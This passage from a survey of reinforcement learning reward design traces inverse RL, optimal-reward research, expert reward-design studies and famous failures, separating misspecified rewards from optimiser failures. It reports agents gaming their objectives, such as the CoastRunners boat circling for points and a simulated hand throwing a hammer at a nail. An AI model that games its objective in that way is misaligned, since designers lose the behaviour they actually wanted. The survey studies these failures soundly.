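When the comparison shows that the cost function is wrong, the designer still has to write a better one. The pilot's flights contain information about what it should reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes how to start with an expert's behaviour and find a reward under which that behaviour is optimal. This reverses the usual problem of finding the best policy for a given reward.

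Many rewards fit any given behaviour. If a person always steers the corridor robot straight to the door, the reward could be 1 at the door, 2 at the door, or zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero. To choose among these candidates, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which departing from the expert's actions would reduce the total reward as much as possible, and among those they favoured small, simple ones.

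Pieter Abbeel and Ng found a way to avoid part of the problem in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2004. They assumed that the expert's unknown reward was a weighted sum of features that the designer could list. For driving, these might include being in the right-hand lane or hitting another car. If φ(s) lists the features of state s and w their weights, a policy's expected return is

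$$w\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s_0)+\gamma\,\phi(s_1)+\gamma^2\phi(s_2)+\dots\big]$$

where μ(π) is the discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects. Two policies that collect nearly the same amounts have nearly the same return under any moderate weights. Suppose the expert collects 8 units of right-hand lane and no collisions, and the learner collects 8 units and 0.1 collisions. If no weight is larger than 1 in size, their returns differ by at most 0.1. The learner can therefore do almost as well as the expert without anyone knowing the expert's true reward.

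The algorithm reaches such a match in rounds. In each round, it chooses weights that put the expert's return as far as possible above that of every policy found so far, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert a clearly higher return than every learned policy. Each round resembles Ng's test but also repairs the reward. If a learned policy matches or beats the expert under the current weights but collects different features, the algorithm changes the weights so that the expert's return is higher. The method still depends on a good optimiser, because a poor policy in any round may result from a failed search rather than from the weights.

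Abbeel and Ng tried this on a simulated highway where the learner's car was faster than the others. Driving suits the method because drivers balance many concerns and would find it hard to put a number on each. A person demonstrated several styles for about two minutes each, and the algorithm learned policies that drove in similar ways. It imitated both a style that avoided collisions and one that hit as many cars as possible, since nothing in it distinguished good driving from bad.

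The Stanford group also used a pilot's demonstrations on a real helicopter. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* describes how these flights helped the researchers find both the model of the helicopter and the reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm then optimised a controller for that model and reward. The helicopter completed a forward flip, a sideways roll and two kinds of funnel. The researchers present these as the first autonomous performances of the manoeuvres on a real radio-controlled helicopter.

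Demonstrations reduce the need to choose weights by hand, but in Abbeel and Ng's method the designer still chooses the features. If no feature measures jerky movement, no choice of weights can penalise it. Their guarantee covers the learner's return in the task it trained on, and they accepted that the algorithm might never recover the expert's actual reward. Suppose a driver always uses the right-hand lane, which is always empty during the demonstration. The driver may prefer the right-hand lane or may prefer empty lanes, and both rewards fit the recording equally well. The difference matters only when the car later meets a slow lorry in the right-hand lane.

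## Agents that did better with a reward different from their designer's (2009–2010)

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the reward function as an adjustable part of the learner and searched for the one that made a given learner most successful. In their experiments, the best reward function was not the one that rewarded only success. With his helicopter test, Ng had instead attributed failure to either the cost function or the learning algorithm, as if an engineer could judge each without the other.

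### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues took the idea from evolution. Animals find play and exploration pleasant, probably because these behaviours helped their ancestors to reproduce, although neither produces offspring directly. In the same way, a designer can score a learner's whole lifetime with a fitness function F and give the learner a different function, the reward r, to learn from. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that leads to the highest average fitness:

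$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \,\in\, \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here A is the learner, 𝓡_A is the set of rewards the designer can choose from, and h is everything that happens when A learns from reward r in an environment drawn at random. The average covers many such environments. The designer varies r to increase F, and for each r the learner adjusts its policy to increase its return under that reward.

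Like U, F represents the designer's objective, but it scores a lifetime of learning instead of a finished policy. Early mistakes lower the score, so a reward that lets the agent learn a decent policy quickly can beat one that leads it to a perfect policy too late. The designer also no longer tries to reduce the reward term of the shortfall to zero. A new reward that raises this term by 10 points but lowers the optimiser term by 30 reduces the total shortfall by 20 points.

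### Hungry and thirsty

In the main experiment, a simulated creature lived for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps divided the grid into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water. Singh and colleagues chose these corners at random for each lifetime, so the creature had to find them.

Eating relieved the creature's hunger for one step. Drinking relieved its thirst until the thirst returned, which happened with probability 0.1 at each step. The creature could not eat while thirsty. Its fitness rose by one for every step without hunger, and drinking itself added nothing.

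The creature used Q-learning with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so four numbers between −1 and 1 defined a reward function. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. For each one, they tried several learning rates and amounts of random exploration and kept the best result, so badly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the differences between reward functions.

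| Condition | Added to fitness | Winning reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

This reward is an odd description of what the designer wanted. It gives twice as much for a meal that leaves the creature thirsty as for one that doesn't, although both add the same fitness, and it distinguishes hunger with thirst from hunger without thirst, although neither adds any. Yet it did better than every reward based on fitness alone, which would give one value to steps without hunger and another to all other steps. Many other rewards also did better, and all of them penalised thirst during hunger.

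The penalty helps before the first meal. Until then the creature is always hungry, so a reward based on fitness alone is the same at every step and can't teach it to drink. Under the winning reward, staying thirsty forever is worth −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5, while waiting by the water and drinking whenever thirst returns is worth about −1.4. The creature can therefore learn to drink before it has ever eaten, and drinking makes it able to eat.

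The creature performed best when its reward was 0.04 lower on steps when it was thirsty, and only penalties close to that value did better than rewarding fitness alone. With some rewards, it was thirsty far less often but ate too little. The penalty is not a difference of potentials, so the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell does not guarantee that adding it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

A second experiment hid the food in boxes, and the food escaped unless the creature ate it one step after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the creature could not earn any fitness during that time. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions penalised the creature slightly less when a box was half-open than when it was closed. A creature with this reward had already learned to open boxes when the food appeared, whereas one rewarded only for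 fitness had to start learning then.

### The worm the agent could not see

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) proposed that limited learners benefit from a reward that differs from the designer's objective, and tested several kinds of limit. In one experiment, a simulated bird lived in a grid of three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. A worm lay at the end of one corridor. When the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two.

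The designer's objective was the number of worms eaten. The bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, using a model it learned from experience, but it saw the worm only when standing on the same square. It also had no record of where it had already looked. Sorg and colleagues gave it the reward

$$R = \beta_E \cdot [\text{has just eaten}] + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term rewards the bird for doing something it has not done recently. Setting β_E to 1 and β_c to 0 gives the designer's own reward. The search settled on 0.147 and 0.989.

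| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Agent that tracks where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the designer's reward, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. A likely explanation is that once it had eaten at the end of one corridor, its model connected food with that square. It kept going back, although no worm could appear there until it had eaten one somewhere else. The recency term made the square it had just visited less attractive, so it moved on to the other corridors.

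In the winning reward, eating a worm adds only 0.147, while choosing an action last taken ten steps ago instead of two adds about 0.40. The comparison is not entirely fair to the designer's reward, because computing c requires storing when the bird last took each action, which also gives the bird a crude memory. Some of the improvement may come from that memory.

In another of their experiments, the agent had a faulty model. The shortest way to the worm led through a dark room of two squares that the agent's sensor could not tell apart. With the designer's reward, the agent kept entering and leaving on the same side because its model predicted that it would come out on the other, and it ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward penalised the agent for entering places where its model predicted badly, so it walked around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step. The best possible agent that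 avoided the room ate 0.0903.

### One reward with two jobs

A designer who uses their own objective as an agent's reward is using one function for two jobs. The function specifies which behaviour the designer prefers, and it steers the agent's learning, much as the learning rate or planning depth does. Treating these two jobs as one is called the preferences–parameters confound. Sorg and colleagues describe using a separate function for each job as "breaking the confound".

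The two jobs can require different reward functions. The worm-count reward matched the designer's objective exactly, so the bird's failure with it was entirely an optimiser failure. An engineer could still repair that failure by changing the reward and leaving the learner alone. The new reward would look misspecified to anyone who didn't know about the bird's poor memory. Whether a reward is good therefore depends on the learner that will use it. The shortfall is still the sum of its two parts, but a large optimiser term does not mean that the engineer must change the optimiser.

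If a learner already maximises the designer's reward as well as any agent could, no other reward can improve the result. Sorg and colleagues showed this in the same corridors with a bird that could always see the worm but planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Reaching the worm never required looking more than eight steps ahead, so the designer's reward was optimal at a planning depth of eight or more. At depth zero, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At depths between these, a different reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

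They conjectured that the same holds for unlimited agents in general. To count as unlimited, an agent must have no limits on its memory, model or learning time, as well as its planning. The hungry and thirsty creature was limited only by its learning time, since Q-learning with a table would eventually have found the best policy for a reward based on fitness.

Searching for a better reward also takes a lot of computation, because the designer has to run the agent for whole lifetimes to test each candidate. So in a later paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis adjusted the reward during the agent's lifetime, using the experience it was gaining.

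### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Most engineers do this search by hand. In a survey of 24 experts by Booth et al., 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Booth et al. then tested how much the result depends on the learner, using the hungry-thirsty grid with lifetimes of 200 steps. They trained Q-learners on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the number of steps without hunger.

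Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for opposite ones. Changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a τ of only 0.11. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave 0.07, but γ also affects which policy is best, so the learning rate is the cleaner test. For 107 rewards written by people, τ between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

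These figures probably exaggerate the effect somewhat, because each score averaged only ten training runs and noise alone lowers the agreement between rankings. Booth et al. ran the most extreme cases more times, and the differences remained. One reward gave 0.1 at each step when the creature was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 at every other step. Across 1,000 runs, it led to between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8, out of a possible 400,000.

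Booth et al. also watched 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, each spend an hour choosing a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. All the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97% of the experts added shaping.

Because the grid was small, Booth et al. could compute the best policy for each submitted reward, which is rarely possible for a real robot. For 53% of the experts, that policy failed the task in at least one arrangement of food and water, so their rewards were misspecified regardless of the learning algorithm. Most experts (83%) chose rewards by rating how good each condition was, and the failures usually arose because they forgot that rewards add up over time. One expert gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −1 for being both. Under that reward, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever,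 which earns about 0.18 per step.

Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy arrangements, 15 (68%) had overfitted it by the study's definition. They had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with a deep Q-learning method and submitted one that scored 1,031. The definition doesn't require the final reward to have worked better with the expert's own algorithm, so some of the 15 may have chosen badly without overfitting.

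Booth et al. advise engineers to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Sorg and colleagues had recommended the same separation. It also makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, because a reward tuned to one algorithm puts the others at a disadvantage.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

The reward that defines the problem can be tested without training an agent. Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to 19 published papers, ten of which they examined in detail.

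One check compares a car that crashes halfway through its journey with a car that stays parked. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for every 100 metres of progress and −20 for a crash. On a ten-kilometre journey, the crashing car earns 50 − 20 = 30 and the parked car earns 0, so the reward wrongly ranks crashing above staying parked. Of the nine rewards with enough published or privately supplied detail to check, seven had this fault.

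With a penalty of 100, the crashing car would earn −50 and correctly rank below the parked car. But a completed journey earns 100, so a car that completes one journey for every two crashes breaks even with the parked car. It travels ten kilometres per crash, so a policy that crashed every eleven kilometres would earn more than staying parked. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the nine rewards and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even the most cautious reward would have favoured driving over staying parked at 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

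| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Shaping that may change the best policy | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a safety guarantee |
| Crash ranked above staying parked | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Too much risk accepted | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes a learner can find | no blatant case |
| Missing outcomes, such as passenger comfort | 10 of 10 rewards, in the reviewers' judgement |
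| Outcomes counted twice | no tally |
| Trial-and-error design | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The last three checks give only warnings. A wrong ranking of two journeys also doesn't prove that the best policy crashes, because a third, safe journey may earn more than either.

An agent learning to drive crashes constantly at first, and with a large crash penalty it may learn never to move. A designer might defend a small penalty for this reason. Knox and colleagues accept the difficulty but object to solving it by changing the reward that defines the task. They suggest setting the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the driving improves.

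### Helping people choose, and automating the search

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tried to help engineers judge a reward before training on it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, they compare a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking by return, using a version of Kendall's τ. In their example, a safe drive earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on one drive in ten earns 4 on average, so it ranks above staying parked, though a person would probably prefer staying parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

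Adding a potential-based reward doesn't change this score, as long as all the behaviours being compared start from the same situations. The score therefore measures how well a reward represents the preferences, but it doesn't measure how much such an addition helps the agent learn.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry-thirsty task. When they saw only the reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 example runs, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time, and six of them did no better than chance. When they also saw the score, they were right 93% of the time. The study was small, and the "expert" ranking came from the task's true measure, which a designer usually doesn't have. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 practitioners did the harder job of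 tuning reward weights from scratch, with and without the score.

Other researchers have used large language models to automate the trial and error. The models write reward functions as code, train a policy on each and revise the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces this approach back to the formula of Singh and colleagues. In one run, a model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors, and the same learning algorithm trained on each for a million steps. The resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

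The study also tested 30 design choices for such systems across several methods and tasks, and only four clearly helped. Techniques that work for one automated designer thus often don't transfer to another, much like the hand-tuned rewards of Booth et al.

Even when the search for a reward function is automated, someone still has to write the fitness function, which can also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that 9 of 67 policies trained on simulated humanoid robots reached at least three quarters of the benchmark's reference score. Two of the researchers watched recordings of these nine and judged all of them unnatural. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

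## A racing boat, a toy block and a simulated runner (2015–2018)

Recordings of the humanoid robots showed faults that were not apparent from their scores. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers who combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks published many videos of absurd behaviour. In one, a boat drives in circles during a race. In another, a robot arm tips over a toy brick it should have picked up, and in a third, a two-legged runner moves along on its back. The three look much alike, since each policy does something pointless fairly well. To tell whether the reward or the optimiser is to blame, a researcher needs to know whether a better policy would have earned a higher return, and the video alone does not show that.

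### A boat that never finished the race

CoastRunners is a computer game about racing motorboats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that learned to play it with the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course and earn no points directly for making progress. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

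The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, arriving just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players. Suppose a human player finishes in two minutes and hits 30 targets. A boat that hits three targets every ten seconds hits 36 in the same time.

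The human players serve the same purpose here as the pilot in Ng's helicopter test. They race better than the program but score lower, so the score ranks the worse behaviour higher. According to the post, circling earns more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way, so even a very fast racer could not outscore the circling boat. A stronger optimiser would therefore not have produced an ordinary race.

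The boat can keep scoring in a loop because the targets reappear. In Ng, Harada and Russell's grid world, the learner could collect each flag only once, so it would have gained nothing by going round again.

The score was a misspecified reward because OpenAI wanted the boat to race. If OpenAI had wanted only points, circling in the lagoon would have been a success. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) praises Atari games as a benchmark because maximising the score is the goal in each, so researchers never have to worry about defining a reward.

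OpenAI proposed three remedies. A program could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course. People could rate the program's attempts, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or a program could train on many similar games and infer that racing games are usually about finishing. OpenAI warned that this last method could carry over the wrong lesson. For example, a program trained on many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as unimportant even when the stakes are much higher. OpenAI did not report testing any of these remedies on the boat, and referred readers to its paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for a longer discussion.

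### A brick tipped on its side

At DeepMind, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The program controlled six joints in the arm and three in the fingers, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The simplest reward was 1 for each step on which the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm is very unlikely to stack two bricks by accident, so the team added rewards for partial progress. The full version was:

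| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers away from the brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as they get closer |
| Fingers at the brick | 0.125 |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as it nears the stacking position |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

While the team was designing these terms, the arm learned to flip the brick instead of picking it up. Popov and colleagues explain that they had calculated the grasping reward with "the wrong reference point on the brick". According to Irpan, the reward depended on the height of a point on the brick's bottom face. If a brick is 4 cm wide and 2 cm tall, tipping it onto its side raises the middle of its bottom face by 2 cm, as much as lifting the brick 2 cm would.

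Popov and colleagues fixed this by correcting the reward. In the published version, the arm earns the grasping reward only when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, so the tipped brick in the example would not qualify. They say the brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it.

Their explanation shows that one term of the reward was wrong, but not that flipping the brick was the best policy. With the published weights, an arm that flipped the brick at step 10 could earn at most 0.5 for each of the remaining 140 steps, or 70 in total. An arm that stacked the bricks by step 50 would earn at least 100. So if the stacking reward was already in place, flipping was a local optimum created by the faulty term, and a stronger optimiser would have stacked the bricks. If the team was training the arm only to grasp, flipping may well have been optimal. Popov and colleagues do not specify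 which terms were active, but correcting the reference point removes the problem in both cases.

They also report a failure that was more clearly a local optimum. The arm held the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose the arm loses 0.5 reward per step for five steps when it puts the brick down. Once the bricks are stacked, it receives 1 per step instead of 0.5, so it recovers the loss in another five steps. The reward clearly favours stacking, but the first move towards it lowers the return.

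The arm also made no progress under the plain stacking reward when both bricks started on the table. Popov and colleagues then kept the same reward, but shortened the training attempts to 50 steps and began each one at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task. Every run learned to stack reliably within a million steps, less than an hour's work for 16 robots. This showed that the reward was good enough and that the arm had previously failed to find it. With the full set of shaping rewards and ordinary starting positions, learning took up to ten million steps. However, choosing starting points this way requires a human demonstrator or a controller that someone has already trained.

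Irpan collected similar stories from colleagues, although he had not seen recordings of the behaviour. In one, a simulated hand was supposed to hammer in a nail, and its reward depended on how far the nail went in. It punched the nail with its fingers instead. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

In another story, an agent learning to navigate a room walked out of bounds, which ended the attempt without a penalty. Inside the room, penalties were frequent and rewards were hard to reach. This could be either kind of failure. If a skilled navigator would have earned a positive total, staying in the room was the better policy and the optimiser had failed to find it. If even a skilled navigator would have lost points overall, leaving at once was the best policy and the reward was misspecified.

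### A runner on its back

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that can run only forwards or backwards, and its reward is its speed. In one of Irpan's videos, a trained policy moves it forward on its back. The learning algorithm was Normalized Advantage Function, a relative of Q-learning for continuous movements.

Irpan gives his best guess at what happened. At first the robot moved at random, and falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so it learned to fall forward. It then learned to turn the fall into a backflip with one strong push, which earned slightly more. After enough backflips it was always on its back, and from there it was easier to learn to wriggle forward than to get up and run.

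Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step for wriggling on its back, 5 for skilled running, and 0.2 for its early attempts to stand up and run. Trying to run lowers its reward at first, so it keeps wriggling. It would have to practise for a long time at the lower reward before running earned more than wriggling. Its experience also comes from its current policy, so the more it wriggles, the less it learns about running.

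The evidence that this was an optimiser failure is indirect, because Irpan reports neither the return of this run nor that of an upright one. The reward is for speed, so if running upright is faster, the reward already favours it and does not need to change. If wriggling had been the fastest way to move, the same behaviour would have been due to a misspecified reward, because the designer wanted a running gait.

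*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports returns that show a similar failure. Hopper, another simulated robot, gets a bonus for every step it survives, so merely staying up for the full 1,000 steps gives a return of about 1,000. Policies trained with DDPG, the algorithm that Popov and colleagues had extended for their arm, learned to do roughly this and averaged 1,632. Policies trained with TRPO, a policy search method that limits the size of each change to the policy, averaged 2,965. Both algorithms had the same reward, so TRPO's result shows that DDPG had missed a better policy.

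In a swimming task, a robot could get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The learning curve then rises and levels off as if the robot had learned to swim. Henderson and colleagues found the problem by watching recordings, and they recommend publishing recordings as well as returns. TRPO averaged 214 on this task, so here too something better than flailing earned more reward.

Irpan thinks such cases are far more common than clever exploitation of a reward, writing, "Reward hacking is the exception." He based this on experience and gave no count.

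### Ten runs that differed only by chance

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines the neural network's initial parameters and the random actions the program tries. Henderson and colleagues trained HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, changing only the seed, and then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a probability of 0.0016 that a difference this large would arise by chance.

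That probability is meaningful only if the researchers chose the grouping before seeing the results, because ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways. The paper does not state whether they did. Even without the test, the experiment shows that a researcher who compared two algorithms with five runs each could have found the same gap and concluded that one algorithm was better. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

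Training can fail by chance even on an easy task. Irpan trained a program to balance a pendulum, with a reward that rose steadily as the pendulum came closer to vertical. After he had fixed all his bugs, three of ten runs still failed. He writes that when a program performs no better than chance, he cannot tell whether it has a bug, has badly chosen settings or was unlucky.

Repeated runs can partly replace the expert pilot in the helicopter test, so no human has to perform the task. If one run earns 3,000 and another earns 1,000 under the same reward, the second is at least 2,000 short of the best possible return. But the comparison cannot show how far the best run is from the optimum. It also cannot show whether the reward is right, because every run of the boat race could end up circling the lagoon and earn a similar return.

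Henderson and colleagues found large differences from other causes that left the reward unchanged. With the same network and settings, three published implementations of TRPO had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. The team also multiplied all rewards by a constant, which scales every return equally and so leaves the best policy unchanged. DDPG still failed to learn on HalfCheetah when the constant was below 0.01, and this failure was entirely due to the optimiser because the task had not changed.

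*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 introduction, still warns that a lucky result from one random seed is not evidence. It advises researchers to use several seeds and save enough information to repeat each run.

### No points to learn from

DQN succeeded on other Atari games but scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge in 2015. In this game, an explorer has to climb ladders, jump over gaps and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key, which brings the first points. This can take hundreds of actions, and one mistake can kill the explorer. A program that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never reaches the key, so the reward is extremely sparse.

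This is the clearest optimiser failure of the period. The game's score was both the benchmark's measure of success and the source of the reward. People can score in the game, and later programs did too, so policies with a much higher return existed.

Some of those programs learned from human play. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used a standard learning algorithm and the game's rewards, but started every attempt from a state in a recording of one successful game. The program did not have to imitate the player. Starting near a reward makes it easier to find by chance. In the maze of ten junctions, a robot that starts two junctions from the door finds it once in sixteen random attempts instead of once in a million. Popov and colleagues had used the same idea in their brick-stacking task.

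Another program, Go-Explore, saved the states it had reached and returned to one of them to explore further, so it did not have to rediscover the whole route each time. Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* gives an average score of over 400,000, compared with 11,347 for the best earlier algorithm. Go-Explore reliably solved the game's three distinct levels and continued through later, nearly identical ones.

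### Every reward cut to one

DQN's designers also changed the reward to help the optimiser. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the first account of the program, describes tests on seven games with the same settings. Because scores vary greatly between games, the program received 1 during training for any gain in points, −1 for any loss and 0 otherwise. This change, called reward clipping, limits the size of the corrections to the network, so one learning rate can work for many games. The paper acknowledges that clipping also prevents the program from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

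In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) show that once the final layer of a network has adapted to the size of its targets, doubling the targets quadruples the corrections to the layers below. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. By this reasoning, targets 1,600 times as large would produce corrections about 2.6 million times as large.

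But clipping also changes which policy is best. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet and a ghost each count as 1 after clipping, so three pellets worth 10 points each count for more than a ghost worth 1,600. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that the program maximises the frequency of rewards instead of their sum, and sometimes behaves quite differently as a result.

They proposed replacing clipping with Pop-Art, a method that changes the scale on which the network learns and leaves the rewards alone. Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and the network predicts

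$$g = \frac{\text{value} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

When μ and σ change, the method adjusts the final layer so that the estimated values stay the same. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1, and the network's output and estimated value are both 2. If a run of large rewards raises μ to 1 and σ to 10, the method changes the output to 0.1, and the estimate is still 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2. Learning then continues with targets of a manageable size.

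*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) measured the effect on a single program that learned 57 Atari games together. The figures give its median score as a percentage of human performance:

| Learning method | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | barely 60% | close to 0% |
| With Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

With the original rewards, the program was maximising the same score the researchers judged it on. It made almost no progress without Pop-Art but reached 101% with it (second row), which shows that the optimiser was at fault. Without Pop-Art, clipping raised the result to nearly 60% by giving the program a less accurate objective that it could learn from. The simulated creature that needed a penalty for thirst had benefited in the same way. With Pop-Art, clipping made much less difference, although the clipped version still did slightly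 better on the median game.

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes reward clipping and discounting as ways of "sculpting the agent's objective". Clipping works well when frequent rewards and high scores go together, but otherwise produces poor policies. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later Atari programs, including Agent57, mostly compress the estimated values instead of the rewards, so that large and small rewards remain distinguishable.

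### Adding reward terms in stages

Clipping simplifies a reward permanently, whereas Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) simplified it only at the beginning of training in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*. They studied robots whose rewards combine many terms, such as reaching a goal, moving smoothly and saving energy. A robot can satisfy some of these terms by standing still, and may never learn the task.

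Suppose a runner has six motors. At each step it earns up to 1 for speed, minus a penalty of 0.5 times its total motor effort. A beginner that thrashes about with an effort of 3 earns 0.1 for speed and has a penalty of 1.5, for a net reward of -1.4. Standing still earns 0. A skilled runner with an effort of 1.2 earns 1 for speed and has a penalty of 0.6, for a net reward of 0.4. Skilled running therefore earns the most, but a beginner improves its return by moving less, until it stops.

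Freitag and colleagues divided the reward into a base part for the task and an auxiliary part for how the robot should behave:

$$r = r_{\text{base}} + w\,r_{\text{aux}}$$

Their method first trains a policy on the base reward alone. It switches to the full reward once the policy has, for a set number of steps, consistently chosen actions with high learned value estimates. The program stores both rewards for every step, so it can reuse its early experience after the switch. Knox and colleagues had suggested a similar approach to crash penalties in driving.

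In the 2025 version of the paper, Freitag and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated control tasks with a penalty for large movements, using two learning algorithms and four seeds. Training in stages matched or outperformed training on the full reward throughout in almost all cases. The difference was largest where the penalty discouraged the movements needed for the task. In some of these tasks, including a running one, the ordinary learner did not learn the task and collected most of its reward from the auxiliary term. Staging made little difference to balancing a pole on a cart, which requires only small movements, and did not help on tasks that neither learner could solve.

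They also trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal among obstacles. It received a reward of 100 for arriving and smaller rewards for progress, and the auxiliary terms covered speed, smoothness and staying close to a planned path. The team left out a penalty for collisions because it had mainly hindered exploration in earlier trials. The staged learners again did better on all the measures, and one kept a high success rate when the auxiliary terms had a large weight.

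In the 2025 version, Freitag and colleagues describe getting stuck on the auxiliary terms as reward hacking. But where the staged learner earned more under the same full reward, the ordinary learner had missed a better policy, so it was stuck in a local optimum. The comparison is clearest for the control tasks with w = 0.5, because that weight was used for both training and scoring. Policies trained with w = 1 were also scored with w = 0.5, so those results do not directly show which policy was better under the training reward.

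Changing the weight on effort can also turn one kind of failure into the other. If the reward for the runner with six motors subtracts all of its effort instead of half, skilled running earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and standing still earns 0. A learner that had mastered running in the first stage of training would then earn more by stopping in the second. In both kinds of failure, a video would show the robot standing still. Training in stages can help with the lower weight, but with the higher one the designer has to change the reward.

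## What the cases share, what they were called and how they were reported

Researchers used very different kinds of evidence to decide whether the reward or the optimiser had caused a failure. Some had a table of exact values for comparison, while others had little more than a video.

| Case | What earned reward | Behaviour | Cause the researchers named | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
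| Box-pushing robot, 1991 | Pushing a box | Pushed on 35 or 27 of 2,000 steps | Infrequent rewards | A modular robot pushed about twice as often | Three modules, each with its own reward |
| Foraging robots, 1994 | Delivering a puck | Learned at most a third of the hand-derived policy | Too little feedback | Scores under three reward schemes | Rewards for more events and for progress |
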